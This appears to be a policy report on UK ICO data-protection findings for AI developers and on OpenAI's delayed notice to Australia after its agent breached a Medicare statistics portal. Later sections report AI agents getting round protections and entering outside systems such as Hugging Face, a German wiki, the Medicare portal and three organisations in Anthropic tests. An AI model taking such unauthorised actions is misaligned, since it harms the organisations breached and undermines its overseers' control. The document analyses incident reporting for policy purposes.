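According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO questioned the developers about five parts of the law: their legal justification for using personal data, sensitive data, transparency, people's right to see their data, and their right to object to its use. The ICO evidently learned about the companies' "legitimate interests assessments", the internal documents in which they justify using data without consent. Companies rarely publish these, so the ICO probably got information that outsiders didn't have.

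### What the ICO found and what the companies promised

The ICO's main criticisms, and the companies' responses, were as follows.

| Subject | Weaknesses | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the use of data | No specific reason for using each type of data at each stage; little evidence that the data were necessary or that safeguards worked | Fuller assessments, updated privacy policies and evidence that training methods protect people |
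| Transparency | Vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data"; information in several different places | New privacy notices about training, or clearer versions of existing ones |
| Requests from individuals | Unclear instructions; blanket refusals by some developers | Better processes for handling requests |
| Sensitive data | Developers probably use it, even if they don't mean to | No specific promise reported; the ICO recommended filtering it out |

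National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers didn't sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data.

Published accounts describe specific changes by only two companies. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its public privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses their data at different stages of building a model. Apple has promised to add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and to its internal assessment, which probably only the ICO can check.

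### The legal tests for training data

A company that relies on "legitimate interests" has to pass a three-step test.

1. It must have a specific and lawful purpose. Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025) notes that "training AI models" is unlikely to be specific enough.
2. It must need the data for that purpose. A developer that copies personal data from websites has to show that a less intrusive method, such as licensing data from publishers, wouldn't work.
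3. Its interest must outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

The second step is controversial. The law firm Cooley questioned whether the small market in licensed data could supply enough to train the latest models. That doubt is reasonable, but the ICO left developers free to prove that licensed data is insufficient. Only they can compare a model trained on licensed data with one trained on the open web.

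The third step may be harder to pass. People usually don't know that a developer has copied their data, so they can't object. Society for Computers & Law's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the ICO had received minimal evidence of measures that would reduce this problem.

Sensitive data, which the law calls "special category data", includes information about health, religion, ethnicity and political opinions. A company needs a second justification to use it. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, possible justifications include the person having clearly made the information public, or the company needing it for scientific research. Neither is likely to cover everything in a large dataset. For example, if a neighbour wrote online about someone's cancer, the patient didn't make that information public.

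People can also ask a company for a copy of their data and object to its use. These rights are hard to apply to training data because a developer may be unable to tell which of a thousand people called John Smith is making the request. If so, the developer must let the person supply more details.

The model itself may contain personal data too. The ICO says this depends on the model, and that developers should test whether someone could use it to pick out an individual or link several records about the same person. This could complicate safety testing, because if a model can reproduce people's email addresses or passwords from its training data, a developer that gives its weights to government evaluators may also be giving them personal data.

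### Where customers' conversations come in

The report is most relevant to users' conversations when a developer trains on them. TLT advises companies that do this to tell users clearly, explain how to opt out, and check that training is compatible with their original reason for collecting the data. The ICO found that many privacy notices didn't make clear whether they applied to users or to people whose data came from elsewhere, so a user might not have known whether a notice covered their chats.

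When a business customer, such as a hospital, buys a chatbot for its staff, the customer will often be the "controller", which decides how to use the data, and the developer a "processor", which follows the customer's instructions. The developer then can't decide on its own to give the conversations to a regulator. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* asked how organisations decide which role they have, since one company may have different roles at different stages.

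### One request for conversation logs

Safety officials generally want companies to keep and share more records. Data protection law requires companies to have a purpose and a legal basis for handling personal data, and to handle no more than the purpose needs. These demands conflict most clearly over conversation logs.

UK AISI normally tests models without customers' records. Suppose it asks a developer for 400,000 British conversations about dangerous pathogens, including users' names, to find out how often the model's safeguards fail. The company has to decide whether it may share the logs voluntarily.

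1. **Purpose.** "AI safety" is too vague, but measuring how often safeguards fail on questions about pathogens is specific. The company collected the conversations to answer its users, so it must also show that this new use is compatible with the old one. Recent changes to the law make that easier for some purposes, such as public security.
2. **Legal basis.** The company could rely on legitimate interests. It could also consider a newer basis, "recognised legitimate interests", which the law firm CMS dates to 5 February 2026. That basis covers purposes such as national security, crime and emergencies, as well as some requests from public bodies that need data for their official tasks. A company using it doesn't have to weigh its interest against its users', but must still show that sharing the data is necessary.
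3. **Necessity.** The request probably fails here. If the safeguards fail in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 2,000 would normally give an estimate between 4% and 6%. UK AISI doesn't need the other 398,000 conversations, or anyone's name. It might not need real conversations at all if it could learn enough by putting its own questions to the model.
4. **Balance.** Under ordinary legitimate interests, the company must consider students, nurses and worried patients who never expected a government to read their questions. Removing identifying details, deleting the sample after a few months and forbidding its use for other purposes would all help.
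5. **Sensitive data.** A person who asks about an infection may reveal that they have it. The company therefore needs the second justification, perhaps scientific research or a substantial public interest that the law recognises.
6. **Transparency, access and objection.** The company should tell users that it may share conversations with government evaluators. Users could ask for a copy of what it shared and who received it. They could also object, and the company would have to stop unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

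A request for 2,000 conversations without names might pass these tests. UK AISI would still learn how well the safeguards worked, so it would lose very little by following the law in this case.

The answer changes if officials want to find the few users who are trying to make a weapon, because they would need to search all 400,000 conversations and identify some of the users. But that is a job for the police or an intelligence agency, and the law provides separately for crime and emergencies.

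Deciding how long companies should keep conversations is harder. British law sets no general time limit, but a company must delete personal data once it no longer needs it. In the Canadian case, OpenAI banned the user eight months before her attack, so a company that deleted banned users' conversations after six months would have had nothing left to re-examine. It would be difficult to justify keeping every user's conversations in case one becomes important, but much easier to justify keeping conversations for a fixed period after banning a user over threats of violence.

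Data protection law is a poor reason to withhold test results, though, because most results describe how a model answered an evaluator's questions, and a company can usually remove any personal details.

### Who can check the promises

The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress. In its announcement, it doesn't set deadlines, promise a public progress report or say which companies have already made changes and which have only promised them. Outsiders can compare old and new privacy notices, but they can't see whether a company has improved its internal assessment or its filters.

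Poireault quotes the ICO's warning that it "will intervene" if organisations expose people to avoidable harm or lack adequate safeguards. The promises are no more detailed than those in the White House accord, but they are firmer because a developer that ignores them risks an investigation and a fine under existing law.

Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* is sceptical because the companies were mostly promising to obey rules that already applied to them. It suggests that a sceptic might ask what happens when a company "ignores the law, but is very large". This criticism has some force, because the ICO acknowledges that current training methods make compliance technically difficult and is raising the problem with the government. A small firm that couldn't easily comply might not expect the same patience.

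The ICO chose a fairly gentle approach from the start. Its 2025 strategy planned formal audits only for police forces, according to Mondaq. Ministers have also pressed it to support the industry. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", as the ICO reported that May. Their letter came after the supervision programme had begun, so it can't be why the ICO chose to negotiate, but it may have made the ICO less willing to issue fines later.

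Negotiation also saves time and money. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023, and TikTok didn't drop its appeal and agree to pay until September 2026. Ten similar cases would have taken years and a large part of the regulator's budget. The ICO still fines technology companies when it considers the harm serious. The law firm Stephenson Harwood cites the ICO's penalties against Reddit and MediaLab.AI over children's data. A fine against one AI developer might also have settled a disputed legal point for all of them, which private negotiations can't do.

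### The ICO's questions about AI agents

The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI about recent tests and uses of AI agents. It wants to know what risk assessments and safeguards they and their testing partners had in place when some agents reportedly got round protections and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face. These enquiries were still under way when the ICO announced them in October.

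The regulator's concern has grown quickly. In January it published what NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK* quotes as "early-stage thinking on speculative opportunities and risks", and by October it was asking about real intrusions. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

UK AISI had disclosed in the summer that agents took unauthorised actions during its tests. The ICO hasn't said whether it was asking about those tests, but UK AISI, as a public body, also has to follow data protection law.

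Alongside these enquiries, the ICO asked developers, businesses and experts to submit evidence on AI agents by 20 November. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) lists six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and limits on the purposes data can be used for, and the legal basis for using data. The ICO will use the evidence in its guidance and in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

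Detailed records can help protect privacy in these cases. An agent that breaks into another organisation's system may read or copy the names, messages and passwords stored there. To find out whose data it took, investigators need a log of which files it opened and what it sent elsewhere. A developer that deletes the log too soon, or never keeps one, might be unable to tell the victims what happened.

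## OpenAI's late report to Australia of a breach by its agent

By 12 August 2026, OpenAI's security team had found from the company's records of agent activity that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government website in June. OpenAI told the government 29 days later. The website provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, hadn't noticed the breach.

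OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine for an internal test. The agent got aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The records of an internal test presumably contained no customers' conversations, so OpenAI didn't need to delay reporting the breach to protect customers' privacy.

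### From the breach to the hearing

On 23 November the Australian government gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs them from those messages. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | |
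| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw and takes the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 5 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 12 |

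The email came 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four days to confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The Australian AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

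OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though Altman may not have known about the breach by then. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had warned in a notice on 11 August that AI agents might find and exploit flaws in online services, so it was an obvious body to call. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that Parliament appointed a committee on 20 August to examine AI's risks. OpenAI knew about the breach by that date, but the government did not.

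### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell Australia about the breach, and its voluntary commitments didn't clearly require it to. The 2023 White House text mentions governments only loosely, and the Seoul text gives priority to a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the US government. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Parliament that they could choose whether to notify, which suggests that OpenAI had no binding notification agreement with Australia.

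Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. In this case that organisation was Services Australia, and the agent doesn't seem to have reached any personal information. The law also allows 30 days to assess a possible breach, so OpenAI's 29 days would have been within the limit if it had applied. An audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that Services Australia itself had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

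Australian cybersecurity law requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. Like the privacy rules, this duty applies to the organisation that suffers an intrusion, not to the company whose software caused it.

American law probably didn't make OpenAI report the breach any sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" that state reporting laws covered even the more serious attack on Hugging Face.

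The evidence HeadTopics gives doesn't establish its claim that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police told Parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said in September that the case "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

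### What OpenAI told the inquiry

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to give partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

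That last admission counts partly in the company's favour. OpenAI was late, but it reported something embarrassing that it could probably have kept quiet and that the government might never have discovered.

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. According to Information Age, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about cases in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, only some of it non-public. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. But the week before, the company had said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, so the count could rise.

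Information Age's account of the hearing mentions no question that Kwon refused to answer and no request to give evidence in private. OpenAI may still have given the committee confidential material in writing. It had offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence" in its first email, and the agency checked its own logs to see whether OpenAI's agent had done more than the company reported.

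The Australian government has been less open about its own investigation. On 10 November, it published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In September, Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to say nothing publicly without "mutual agreement". A short period of secrecy was reasonable while the agency secured its systems, but it also gave ministers time to prepare for bad publicity.

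### What the inquiry and the government concluded

The committee sent early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, six days after Kwon's appearance. Its final report has 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents, independent audits, and evaluators embedded in AI companies, like those Anthropic announced in September. Neither the advice nor the recommendations change the law unless Parliament or a regulator acts on them.

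The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. HeadTopics notes that the length of that limit is still unclear.

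Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Such an offence could help if existing laws on computer intrusion depend on a person's intent, since OpenAI says it never meant the agent to enter the portal. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because he thinks it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But the threat of prosecution could make executives less willing to admit a breach that nobody else has noticed.

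### Earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

Scientific American reports that Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and investigate the July attack on it, and published an account without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI admitted the following week, on 21 July, that its models had carried out the attack. OpenAI evidently gave outside reviewers extensive records afterwards, because METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The admission came much faster than the notice to Australia, but Hugging Face was already trying to identify the model responsible.

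Anthropic publicly disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after being given internet access by mistake, according to Sibenco. The faulty tests went back to April, so the disclosure came at least three months after the first of them, about as long as Australia waited. It isn't clear from published accounts when Anthropic discovered the breaches, whether it told the three organisations before the public, or what records it showed to outside reviewers. It is therefore hard to say whether Anthropic was quicker than OpenAI once it knew. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

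OpenAI's dealings with Europe are a more useful comparison. On 7 September, three days before OpenAI emailed Australia, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a German wiki, Fortune reports. Unlike Australia, the EU already had a named recipient and legal deadlines for such reports. The Commission wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so OpenAI may have been late there too, but it did send the report to the responsible regulator.

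### Reasons to wait and reasons to report

OpenAI said it delayed the report because it was "validating and investigating the facts". This reason has some merit, because a company that searches billions of test runs will find many ambiguous ones. If it reported every suspicious request to a website, security staff would waste time on harmless cases and might start ignoring the reports. A wrong first account could also cause needless alarm, especially if it mentioned health data.

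But OpenAI had identified the portal by 12 August. Even if the company still didn't know exactly which files the agent had read, it knew whom to warn, and Services Australia could have closed the portal without a complete list. The agency could also have searched its own logs for evidence that OpenAI didn't have, so it needed early notice more than a finished investigation.

Delay also leaves a flaw open for other people to exploit. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, compared with about two and a half years before AI. OpenAI waited 29 days, about 70 times as long as those 10 hours. Nobody has reported that criminals used this flaw, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure while it waited that none had.

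Legal risk may also have delayed the report, because a cautious lawyer would want to know the facts before the company sent an email that prosecutors might read. OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and soon after OpenAI reported the breach, the government set up a taskforce to consider whether it was a crime.

Australia already has "limited use" rules that protect some information companies give the authorities about cyber incidents. The committee wants to extend them so that regulators couldn't use a compulsory report to penalise the company that made it. Regulators could still impose penalties based on evidence they found themselves. This seems fair if the protection covers only prompt reports, because a company that waits for months would lose it.

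### What a reporting clause would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had promised to tell the Australian Signals Directorate within three days of having reasonable grounds to suspect that its model had entered a government system without permission. The recipient, trigger and deadline in that promise would each have made a difference.

The recipient matters because the email sat unread in a public inbox and took five days to reach the Directorate. Notifying the Directorate directly would also have alerted specialists at once, although they would still have needed to tell ministers.

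The trigger would have covered the breach even though the agent took no personal information. A clause limited to serious harm would probably not have covered it, since the government called the impact minor. The wording "reasonable grounds to suspect" also stops a company from delaying the deadline by continuing to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and counts events that nearly cause harm as incidents. The rapid review likewise recommended that the government support near-miss reporting.

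How much time the clause saves depends on the deadline. The table assumes that the period starts on 12 August.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days earlier than the actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| 30 days | 11 September | None |

A 30-day deadline would have changed nothing, so the length of the reporting period, which Australia hasn't settled, is important. OpenAI has since set itself shorter targets. An email from a minister's office on 18 September cites press reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August. But those targets are for telling the public, and the minister's staff didn't know whether they applied to the Medicare breach.

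If the three-day clause had applied, and officials had still needed about four days to confirm the flaw, the portal would have gone offline around 19 August instead of 15 September. It would have been exposed for about 61 days after the breach, rather than 88.

Companies have proposed a similar system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for participants to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee they would welcome compulsory reporting.

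A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, Australia would also need to require developers to monitor their agents during tests. The government is considering a duty to maintain security controls throughout development, which could include such monitoring. The committee's embedded evaluators could check whether companies were doing it.
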